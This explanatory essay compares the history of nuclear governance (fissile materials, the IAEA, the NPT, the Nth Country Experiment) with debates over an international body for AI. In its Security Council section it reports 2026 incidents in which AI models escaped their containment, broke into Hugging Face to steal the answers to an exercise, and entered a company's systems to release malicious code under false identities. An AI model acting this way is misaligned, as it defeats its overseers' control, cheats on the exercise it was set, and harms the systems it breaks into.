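# How nuclear governance overcame obstacles now said to be unique to AI

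## Nuclear technology and the agreements that govern it

Nuclear governance is the set of treaties, inspections and export rules through which states try to keep civilian nuclear technology out of weapons programmes and limit what nuclear-armed states do with their weapons. Its foundations are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957; a 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to more states.

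These agreements have come up again in debates over artificial intelligence (AI). In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent for regulating technology when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Critics object that AI is too different from nuclear technology for the precedent to apply, because knowledge of AI spreads easily, private firms build it, and experts dispute its dangers. Those who defend the comparison reply that nuclear technology had the same features and still came under international rules. Both sides assume some knowledge of how bombs work and what the treaties require.

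### Fission in a reactor and in a bomb

Nuclear power stations and bombs both use fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks into two smaller nuclei and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Fission releases about a hundred million times as much energy per atom as a typical chemical reaction, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts.

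The number of new neutrons that split other nuclei determines whether the reaction dies out, holds steady or grows. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface to sustain the reaction. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which enough neutrons stay inside to keep the reaction going. It depends on the material, its density and its surroundings, since some substances reflect escaping neutrons back in.

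A reactor operator wants each fission to cause, on average, exactly one more. Control rods limit the intensity of the reaction and a cooling system removes the heat, as the US Department of Energy explains in *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023). In a common type of power station, the heat turns water to steam, which drives turbines that generate electricity.

In a bomb, the number of fissions has to double repeatedly before the material blows itself apart. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that 80 doublings can fit into a millionth of a second. Starting from one neutron, 80 doublings give 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24. Including all the earlier rounds, the total is about 2.4 × 10^24 fissions, close to the number of atoms in one kilogram of uranium-235. Fission of that kilogram yields an explosion equal to about 18,000 tons of TNT. About one kilogram of material fissioned in each of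 the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

Both bombs contained much more than a kilogram, because most of the material flies apart before it can react. The Hiroshima bomb held about 60 kilograms of uranium and fired one piece into another to make more than a critical mass. The Nagasaki bomb used chemical explosives to compress about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Compression reduces the amount of material needed, because doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter.

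### Why the material is the hard part

Fissile material means plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. It does not occur naturally in usable form. The International Panel on Fissile Materials regards the difficulty of producing it as the main technical barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, takes the same view in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Design is less of an obstacle, at least for a crude weapon. The Hiroshima type is simple enough that weapon-makers have built and stockpiled it without a nuclear test.

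One way to get the material is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. These two isotopes, forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons, behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by about one percent. Modern plants use centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that it presses against the wall with more than 100,000 times the force of gravity. The heavier molecules gather slightly closer to the wall, and the plant draws off one stream a little richer in uranium-235 and another a little poorer. A single centrifuge achieves very little, so operators pass the richer stream through many of them in succession.

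The longer operators enrich uranium, the higher its concentration of uranium-235. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. From 20 percent upwards, the IAEA classes the product as highly enriched uranium, which a state could use directly in a weapon of practical size, though weapon designers generally want 90 percent or more. The same technology can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material, and the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that operators could reconfigure a commercial fuel plant to make bomb material. A bomb also requires only a modest amount of natural uranium. A tonne contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, so the 25 kilograms that the IAEA associates with one bomb could in principle come from under four tonnes, though real plants need more because some uranium-235 always remains in the waste.

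Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which soon decays to neptunium-239 and then to plutonium-239. Any reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some plutonium, whatever its owner intends. To extract it, workers dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the whole operation has to run by remote control behind heavy shielding. The chemistry has been in the published literature since international conferences in the 1950s and 1960s.

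Plutonium from power reactors can be used in bombs, although many people in the nuclear industry once believed otherwise. Fuel that stays in a reactor for long builds up plutonium-240, which emits stray neutrons and can start the chain reaction too early. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials calculates that even if the chain reaction started at the earliest possible moment, a Nagasaki-type weapon would yield the equivalent of about 1,000 tons of TNT. The US Department of Energy concluded in a 1997 report that both beginners and advanced nuclear states could use such plutonium in weapons.

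IAEA inspectors use a unit called the "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures are approximate and include an allowance for production losses, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, cautions against treating them as the minimum a bomb requires. The United States has declassified the fact that 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a more modern design.

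*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimated that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Most of the uranium is in weapons or available for them. Most of the plutonium, about 430 tonnes, comes from civilian programmes or is covered by a pledge against weapons use. At 8 kilograms each, that is more than 50,000 significant quantities. The difficulty, as *Breaking down the jargon* (Hickey, 2021) explains, is that the same materials and processes serve both civilian and military purposes.

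### What the three agreements require

**The IAEA (1957).** The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) came into force on 29 July 1957. It gives the agency two jobs, to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The second job is the origin of safeguards, the measures by which the IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under Article XII, safeguards apply to projects that the agency assists and to activities that states ask it to cover, so joining the agency does not by itself open a state's plants to inspection. Where safeguards apply, inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material. They report violations to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which must inform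 the United Nations Security Council of any violation it finds.

**The 1963 test ban.** The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and any other state may join. Each party agrees not to carry out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, or to help anyone else do so. The ban includes explosions that a state describes as peaceful. Underground explosions remain lawful if they spread no radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts them. The treaty does not provide for on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place on a state's territory. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

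**The NPT (1968, in force 1970).** The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. All other members agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, the treaty affirms every member's right to civilian nuclear energy, and all members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. A member may withdraw with three months' notice, on the same grounds as under the test ban.

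Hickey points out that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing. A non-nuclear-weapon state may lawfully make material that could be used in a bomb, as long as the material stays in peaceful use and under safeguards.

IAEA inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. Of the 717 facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2021, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, 681 came under the comprehensive agreements that the NPT requires of non-weapon states. Only 11 were facilities that the five weapon states had volunteered. The other 25 were in India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never signed the NPT and accept inspection only at particular sites. The agency's account of its 2024 inspections showed the same pattern, according to *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* in Nuclear Engineering International.

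Membership of the NPT is otherwise nearly universal, with 191 states parties in 2021. North Korea, which joined in 1985, is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003. The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. Regional disputes prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022, and the May 2026 meeting deadlocked over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

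### Dates from 1938 to 1997

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1938 | Discovery of nuclear fission |
| 2 December 1942 | First controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago |
| 16 July 1945 | First nuclear test, by the United States |
| August 1945 | Atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1949 | First Soviet nuclear test |
| 20 December 1951 | First usable electricity from a reactor, in Idaho |
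| 8 December 1953 | President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations |
| 26 October 1956 | IAEA Statute opens for signature |
| 29 July 1957 | IAEA Statute enters into force |
| 31 January 1961 | IAEA Board approves the first safeguards rules, for small reactors |
| 1961 | UN General Assembly unanimously backs Ireland's resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons |
| 5 August 1963 | Signing of the 1963 test ban, in force from 10 October |
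| 1 July 1968 | NPT opens for signature |
| 1970 | NPT enters into force |
| 1972 | IAEA model for comprehensive safeguards agreements |
| May 1974 | India's first nuclear test |
| 11 May 1995 | NPT parties extend the treaty indefinitely |
| September 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, covering underground tests as well, opens for signature |
| 1997 | Model Additional Protocol, with wider reporting and inspection duties |

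### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training and running a model both require compute, which is the computing power supplied by specialised chips.

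*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, a physical input that governments might control, and some also propose measures to prevent the theft of model weights. An "IAEA for AI" means an international body that sets standards for advanced AI and inspects for compliance.

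## The case that AI is different, and the historical reply

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Governments argued over the nuclear precedent at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired a meeting on AI and international security and compared the present moment to the dawn of the atomic age. He said the international community now had to regulate AI "just as with the atom back then" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on behalf of the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure".

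The Council had held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that this meeting was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Incidents that summer prompted it. Barrot explained in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that models built by OpenAI had got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet. Between 9 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

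The companies themselves asked for rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to work out how to verify what models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also told the Council that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology", BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported.

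Other governments took positions between those of Barrot and Kratsios. Britain wanted a single set of global standards. China's ambassador insisted that every country should choose its own AI technology and warned against rival blocs, though China does not oppose oversight within a UN framework (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026, in Chinese). Two days later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for an international organisation for AI (Noovo Info, *IA*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to agree on a framework within a year, with independent monitoring (Xinhua, *Guterres appelle à la mise en place d'un cadre multilatéral*, 2026).

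Kratsios argued that global controls are undesirable, and nuclear history cannot settle that question. Since 2023, specialists have been making a different argument, that such controls would not work for AI even if the major powers wanted them. Nuclear history bears more directly on this second objection.

### Why critics reject the nuclear model

Altman suggested an IAEA for AI in May 2023, and rebuttals followed within weeks. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued that people understood how nuclear weapons might destroy the world, but nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could. Urgent threats had driven states to build and tighten nuclear safeguards. He concluded that governments would not act together on AI until they agreed on what the threat was and found it credible.

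In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable existential risk from early on, and that fear of nuclear war was a key motive for both the IAEA and the NPT. But they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and thought that talk of extinction distracted from documented harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

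Both pieces predate the incidents of 2026. A model that breaks into another company's systems is evidence that developers can lose control of what they build, a worry that was much easier to call hypothetical in 2023. This weakens Stewart's point, but the point still has some force because such a break-in is not evidence of a path to extinction, and governments still disagree about what the threat is.

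Afina and Lewis also argued that AI leaves inspectors with little to look for. The materials for a bomb leave measurable signatures, so inspectors can detect secret work from the tiniest traces. AI is essentially software. Training a model may take a supercomputer, but the finished model can spread anywhere, especially if its developer publishes it. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, with the exception of Iraq in the late 1980s, but argue that this kind of checking depends on materials for which AI has no equivalent.

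Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), made the most systematic case, on three grounds:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb.
- AI has no excludable input, meaning nothing essential that some states can hold and deny to others.
- AI's strategic value is continuous. A slightly better model is slightly more useful, while even a crude bomb transforms a state's position.

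Horowitz and Kahn base most of their conclusion on AI's lack of an input that suppliers can withhold. They describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which supplies nuclear materials to some countries and withholds them from others. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. The closest candidate in AI is the advanced chip, which depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan dominates manufacturing, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC relies on, and Nvidia dominates design. But restricted chips are reportedly being smuggled into China on a large scale, and Chinese firms have strong incentives to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given result. And if openly published models slightly behind the best are good enough for most purposes, states have less need for the restricted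 chips. Horowitz and Kahn therefore think export controls can delay the spread of AI but not prevent it.

Horowitz and Kahn slightly oversimplify the nuclear side. They call plutonium and enriched uranium minerals and write of finite, concentrated raw materials, but both substances are manufactured. The scarcity is in the plants that make them, and a determined state can build one given time and money. This makes the nuclear bottleneck look more like the chip industry than they allow.

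Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, disagree with Horowitz and Kahn about chips. They regard the need for finite physical inputs as the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies, and note that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Their comparison table lists ten similarities, including catastrophic risk, great-power rivalry and both peaceful and military uses. It also lists ten differences, including that AI is decentralised, often openly available, rapidly getting cheaper and led by the private sector, and that it has not yet caused mass deaths. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments built two.

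Klyman and Piliero argue that the main problem comes after training. Governments might limit who can build the most advanced models, but once a developer releases one, nobody can recall it. Users can also cheaply remove its safety restrictions by training it a little further on dangerous data.

Most of these critics still want international rules, but of a different kind. Afina and Lewis favour a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, along with product approval like that for medicines. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero would restrict what states do with AI more than who has it. Their Cold War models include the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulates how warships behave without restricting the ships themselves, and the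 permissive action link, a coded lock for nuclear weapons and a technology the United States shared with the Soviet Union. So the disagreement is mainly about whether an international body could restrict the spread of AI and inspect for compliance, as the IAEA and NPT do for nuclear technology.

### How common the objections are

The same objections appear throughout the academic literature. In the review of 43 works described above, Hatz finds that authors consistently highlight a few differences: AI is intangible software, it advances at unprecedented speed, private industry dominates it, outsiders struggle to monitor it, and there is no consensus on its risks comparable to the one after Hiroshima. She does not count how many works make each point, but as a rough guide, she cites about a dozen on the difficulty of monitoring or verifying AI and only a handful each on private industry and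 on disputed risks.

That sample probably leans towards people who take nuclear history seriously, because Hatz left out works that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or theory or made no recommendations for AI. This makes it significant that so many of the remaining writers worry about verification.

Hatz thinks the critics overlook many uses of the analogy that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely similar. Researchers borrow concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one state from trying to dominate. They study failed plans for warnings. They also point to the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that equally ambitious ones for AI deserve a hearing. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

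This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives much less support to an IAEA for AI. Copying an institution requires a closer resemblance between nuclear technology and AI than Hatz's other uses of the history do.

### How defenders of the comparison answer

In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson argue that many of the critics' points support the nuclear model. They concede that early attempts at international control failed, that the IAEA was not founded until 11 years after Hiroshima, and that the regime depended on American leadership. They also accept that AI and nuclear technology differ technically, but think these differences matter less for governance than the critics suppose.

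Backovsky and Bryson dispute critics' claim that nuclear technology is narrow, arguing that the IAEA deals with medicine, agriculture and law enforcement as well as energy, and audits both public and private installations. They also dispute the claim that AI is intangible, arguing that all computation is physical. It takes space, time and energy, and its infrastructure needs guarding much as a nuclear power plant does. American export controls on advanced chips already resemble the controls on some nuclear equipment.

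They are more interested in why the IAEA worked as an organisation. They argue that it worked because it combines political and technical functions in one central body, with a secretariat independent enough for states to trust it. In 2003 its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, opposed the United States by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

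The IAEA also had more than a decade to prepare before the NPT came into force, and by then it was ready to carry out the inspections. Backovsky and Bryson infer that an AI agency would need a similar period to build expertise and legitimacy, and that governments should therefore found one before they agree on a treaty. On this view, the slowness of nuclear governance, which critics hold against the model, is a reason to start soon. This approach also answers part of Stewart's objection, since an agency could start work before states reach the full consensus that he thinks collective action requires.

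The historical reply to concerns about political resistance is that the IAEA began during the Cold War, and that the Reagan administration rejected the idea of an IPCC-like body in 1985 but came to support it before the IPCC was founded in 1988.

This makes a decent case that an international agency would be useful, but it does not show that the agency could control AI. An inspector cannot tell which computations are dangerous just from the fact that computation is physical, and that fact does not stop anyone from copying the model weights once training ends. In September 2026, Kratsios declined to offer the leadership that Backovsky and Bryson consider essential.

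Röhrlich disputes the critics' picture of the nuclear past. She writes that the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the prospects of nuclear energy as policymakers are about the future of AI today. Several of them believed that they could not stop nuclear weapons from spreading. She considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to prevent proliferation.

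Röhrlich also disputes Klyman and Piliero's claim that nuclear technology came with a clear boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses. They describe enrichment to bomb grade and plutonium reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose. She replies that most proliferation crises centred on disagreement about where the line lay, and that it had to be drawn through political, legal and technical negotiation. Her argument is stronger, at least on reprocessing, which some states carry out in civilian programmes and which the NPT permits.

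Röhrlich's work supplies much of the evidence for the historical reply, but she does not endorse its conclusion or advocate an IAEA for AI. She warns against simple analogies in either direction and says that history provides no blueprints. She notes that states adopted the nuclear rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

### What the reply proves

Set out as premises, the reply runs as follows, where F stands for any feature that critics consider fatal, such as knowledge that spreads easily:

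1. AI has feature F.
2. Critics hold that F defeats international control.
3. Nuclear technology also had F.
4. States brought nuclear technology under international control all the same.
5. Therefore F alone does not defeat international control.

The historical reply is an argument by counterexample. If critics mean that no technology with a particular feature can ever come under control, a single technology that had that feature and did come under control proves them wrong.

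Few critics would make the claim so absolutely, and the reply is weaker against a more cautious version. Suppose critics say that a technology with F has a one in ten chance of coming under control, while defenders say one in two. One success is five times as likely if the defenders are right, so someone who began with no preference between the two views should now favour the defenders by five to one. These numbers are made up, but they show how one case can be evidence without settling much. The nuclear case is weaker evidence if people chose to study it *because* states managed to govern the technology, since an observer who only hears about successes learns very little from another.

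Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's caution that nuclear history is a sample of one, and Ord's that history provides no direct counterfactuals. For example, we cannot observe how many states would have built nuclear weapons without the NPT.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what counts as control. It is true if control means rules that nearly all states accept and that inspectors check, but false if it means that no further state acquires the bomb, since a few have done so outside the NPT. Anyone who applies the looser standard to nuclear technology should also apply it to AI, though that standard may not be enough if a single uncontrolled AI system could do catastrophic harm.

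The historical reply also considers each obstacle separately, though obstacles may do more damage in combination. Knowledge of how bombs work could spread without giving every state a bomb, because fissile material remained hard to make. If knowledge of another technology spread just as easily and there were no such bottleneck, that technology could escape control. Horowitz and Kahn make this kind of argument about excludable inputs, and showing that nuclear secrets also leaked does not answer it.

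McNamara (2024) takes a position somewhere between the two camps in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* and applies the same thought to norms. He argues that the stigma against acquiring nuclear weapons has helped to restrain states, but that it is only one of several safeguards, and that sophisticated nuclear weapons are hard to replicate. Many AI technologies are easy to replicate once someone has paid for the initial innovation. He therefore expects stigma alone to come under serious pressure, and suggests that governments reinforce it by licensing developers and tracking the chips they use.

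Even if the historical reply succeeds completely, it only removes a reason to expect control of AI to fail. Control could still fail because leading states do not want it, or because AI poses some obstacle that nuclear technology never did.

### Four questions to ask of each obstacle

The gaps in the argument suggest how to test it against the historical record. For each obstacle there are four things to find out:

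1. **Was the obstacle present in the nuclear case at similar strength?** Private companies played some part in almost every modern technology. The comparison only helps if they had comparable power over this one.
2. **Did governments remove the obstacle or avoid it?** If states signed a treaty only after experts had settled their differences, the treaty is poor evidence that states can agree while experts are still arguing.
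3. **By what means did they do so?** The answer may be some other property of nuclear technology, such as the scarcity of its materials, that made the obstacle manageable.
4. **Does AI offer the same means, or a workable substitute?** If it does not, the obstacle could defeat control of AI even though it did not defeat control of nuclear technology.

The line between peaceful and military use was blurred for nuclear technology too. Governments worked around this by leaving enrichment legal and having inspectors check the material. That works because inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium and know how many bombs a given amount could make. They could also count AI chips, but the number of chips in a building is a much weaker indicator of whether the models they run are dangerous.

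## Knowledge that could not be kept secret

Critics of an IAEA for AI argue that knowledge of AI spreads too easily for governments to control. Knowledge of nuclear weapons also spread easily, and the US government published some of it.

### How nuclear knowledge spread

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an account of how it had built the bomb. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote it for General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Smyth Report described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and explained the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* recounts that the report became a bestseller and was translated into at least six languages. Smyth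 paid a $2 fee so that anyone could reproduce the whole text.

Groves held back engineering details but let Smyth say roughly which methods of making fissile material had worked, since he expected people to learn that from the newspapers anyway. Some critics at the time thought the working methods were the more important secret, because a rival who knew them would discover the details while pursuing them. Information also could not be withdrawn once it was published. The first edition of Smyth's report mentioned that an unforeseen side effect of fission had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors, which made the plutonium. The next American edition left that sentence out, but in 1948 the physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that the Russian translation included it, word for word.

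The Soviet Union also had spies. Jill Gibson of Los Alamos National Laboratory names four men who passed on secrets from the wartime laboratory: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the army machinist David Greenglass and the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was similar to the Nagasaki bomb.

Fuchs's spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, according to Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs*. In March 1946 a US committee that included Groves considered the effect of a smaller disclosure, the technical information that other governments would need to discuss international control. Its covering letter to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) said this might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The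 committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast, but the Soviet Union took four years.

Soviet scientists followed the American route, but spies could not supply the uranium they needed. It came at first from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Prospectors then found deposits in Central Asia, where prisoners mined them, according to The New York Review of Books.

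In August 1955 governments released much more information at a UN conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented reactor research that their governments had until recently kept secret, including the chemistry for separating plutonium from spent fuel. The aim was to spread civilian nuclear power, but the same chemistry can be used in a weapons programme.

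Centrifuge technology spread through theft and trade. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also supplied Libya with a bomb design. But when Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had neither a bomb nor a plant that could enrich the uranium for one.

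### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to worry about an unknown "Nth country" that might come next. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed US nuclear weapons, set out to learn how hard it would be for such a country to design a bomb without secret information. It gave the job to young physicists who had never worked on weapons.

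David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both recently finished doctorates, began working half time on the project in May 1964. Robert Selden, an army officer with a doctorate on liquid helium, joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They started with very little relevant knowledge. In Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, Dobson recalls that he had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden says that all he knew about explosives was that TNT was the name of one.

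The physicists had to produce a credible design for a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a few such bombs would noticeably affect a small country's foreign relations. They could use any unclassified publication, and could ask a committee of laboratory staff for calculations and experiments based on techniques in the open literature. They were to assume that their imaginary country could make any material into any shape, so they didn't have to solve manufacturing problems. They were also told that the country could afford only one fissile material.

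All exchanges with the committee were in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through a facial expression. The committee also volunteered no information. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compare the committee to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the driver is heading the wrong way.

The team chose a Nagasaki-type plutonium bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They later wrote that they could have finished a Hiroshima-type uranium bomb much sooner. Two Livermore scientists who reviewed the work, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, commented that a real government might care more about quick results.

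The first complete design was ready in December 1965 and the final one in September 1966. The laboratory ended the experiment on 10 April 1967 with a hypothetical test, in which its own weapon designers calculated how the device would perform. The project took about three person-years, almost half of it spent on the write-up. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtained many of the documents, reports that the plans were detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

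It is less clear whether the design would have worked. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who coordinated the experiment, told him it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The State Department called the design workable. But Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that censors had removed the technical findings and that the surviving fragments of Eby and Germain's review are unfavourable. The laboratory's calculations disagreed with some of the team's numbers, and the reviewers considered the team's confidence in the yield unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected a yield of no more than a few kilotons, if the bomb worked at all.

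Documents published in 2025 confirm that Frank told officials the experiment had succeeded, but they don't give the yield, so Wellerstein's doubts remain reasonable. Those doubts matter less for a real country, which could test its components and correct mistakes. The team complained that having to submit a final design without that feedback made their task harder.

The experiment also doesn't show that just anyone could design a bomb. Frank doubted that any three physicists chosen at random could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of new American PhDs. He also rejected the popular idea that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

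The cost estimates in the summary report show that producing plutonium was a larger obstacle than designing the bomb, which took three person-years. A factory making five to ten bombs a year would need about 400 staff, and plutonium would be the largest expense. Making 50 kilograms a year required a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which typically cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, in 1960s dollars.

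### Why control turned to materials

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, on international control of atomic energy, had already concluded that any effort to "confine the inquiring human mind" would fail. It is named after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who led the five consultants who wrote it. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was one of the five. The consultants observed that competent scientists everywhere knew most of the basic physics, and that the bomb depended on the same kinds of industry that countries wanted for their own prosperity.

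So they looked for something that governments could confine, and settled on uranium, the only substance found in nature in significant amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. They wrote that protection against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult if people could get it from clay or iron. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly substantial amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of uranium and thorium occur only in special geological conditions, which limits the number of places to watch.

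They then classed a nuclear activity as dangerous if it helped a country solve one of the three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and making that into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were therefore dangerous, while medical tracers and small research reactors were safe. An international authority would carry out all the dangerous activities, and countries and companies could do the rest under licence.

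Letting only the authority mine uranium would make violations much easier to recognise, because any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine's owner intended. Barnard and colleagues saw no prospect of security in inspection without such a rule. They cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant against diversion would take 300 inspectors. They also expected an agency that did no research of its own to fall behind the people it was watching.

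Governments eventually followed the consultants' advice to control nuclear materials, but not their advice to put plants under international ownership. The Baruch Plan, the American version of the scheme, failed at the United Nations. The IAEA instead inspects plants that remain under national control, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had dismissed. Nuclear history supports their focus on materials more than their case for international ownership.

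The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also misplaced part of the boundary between safe and dangerous activities. It said that "denatured" plutonium would be unsuitable for bombs without complex processing, but later findings about plutonium from power reactors undermined that hope. The report did predict that the boundary would move, and noted that nothing in nature required enrichment plants to be as large and power-hungry as those at Oak Ridge. Centrifuges later made it possible to enrich uranium with much smaller equipment, which made Khan's trade possible.

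### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced chips are the AI input usually suggested as controllable. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal (2024), in which participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict essential inputs to states that stayed outside. The proposal is named after Atoms for Peace and offers a bargain much like the NPT's.

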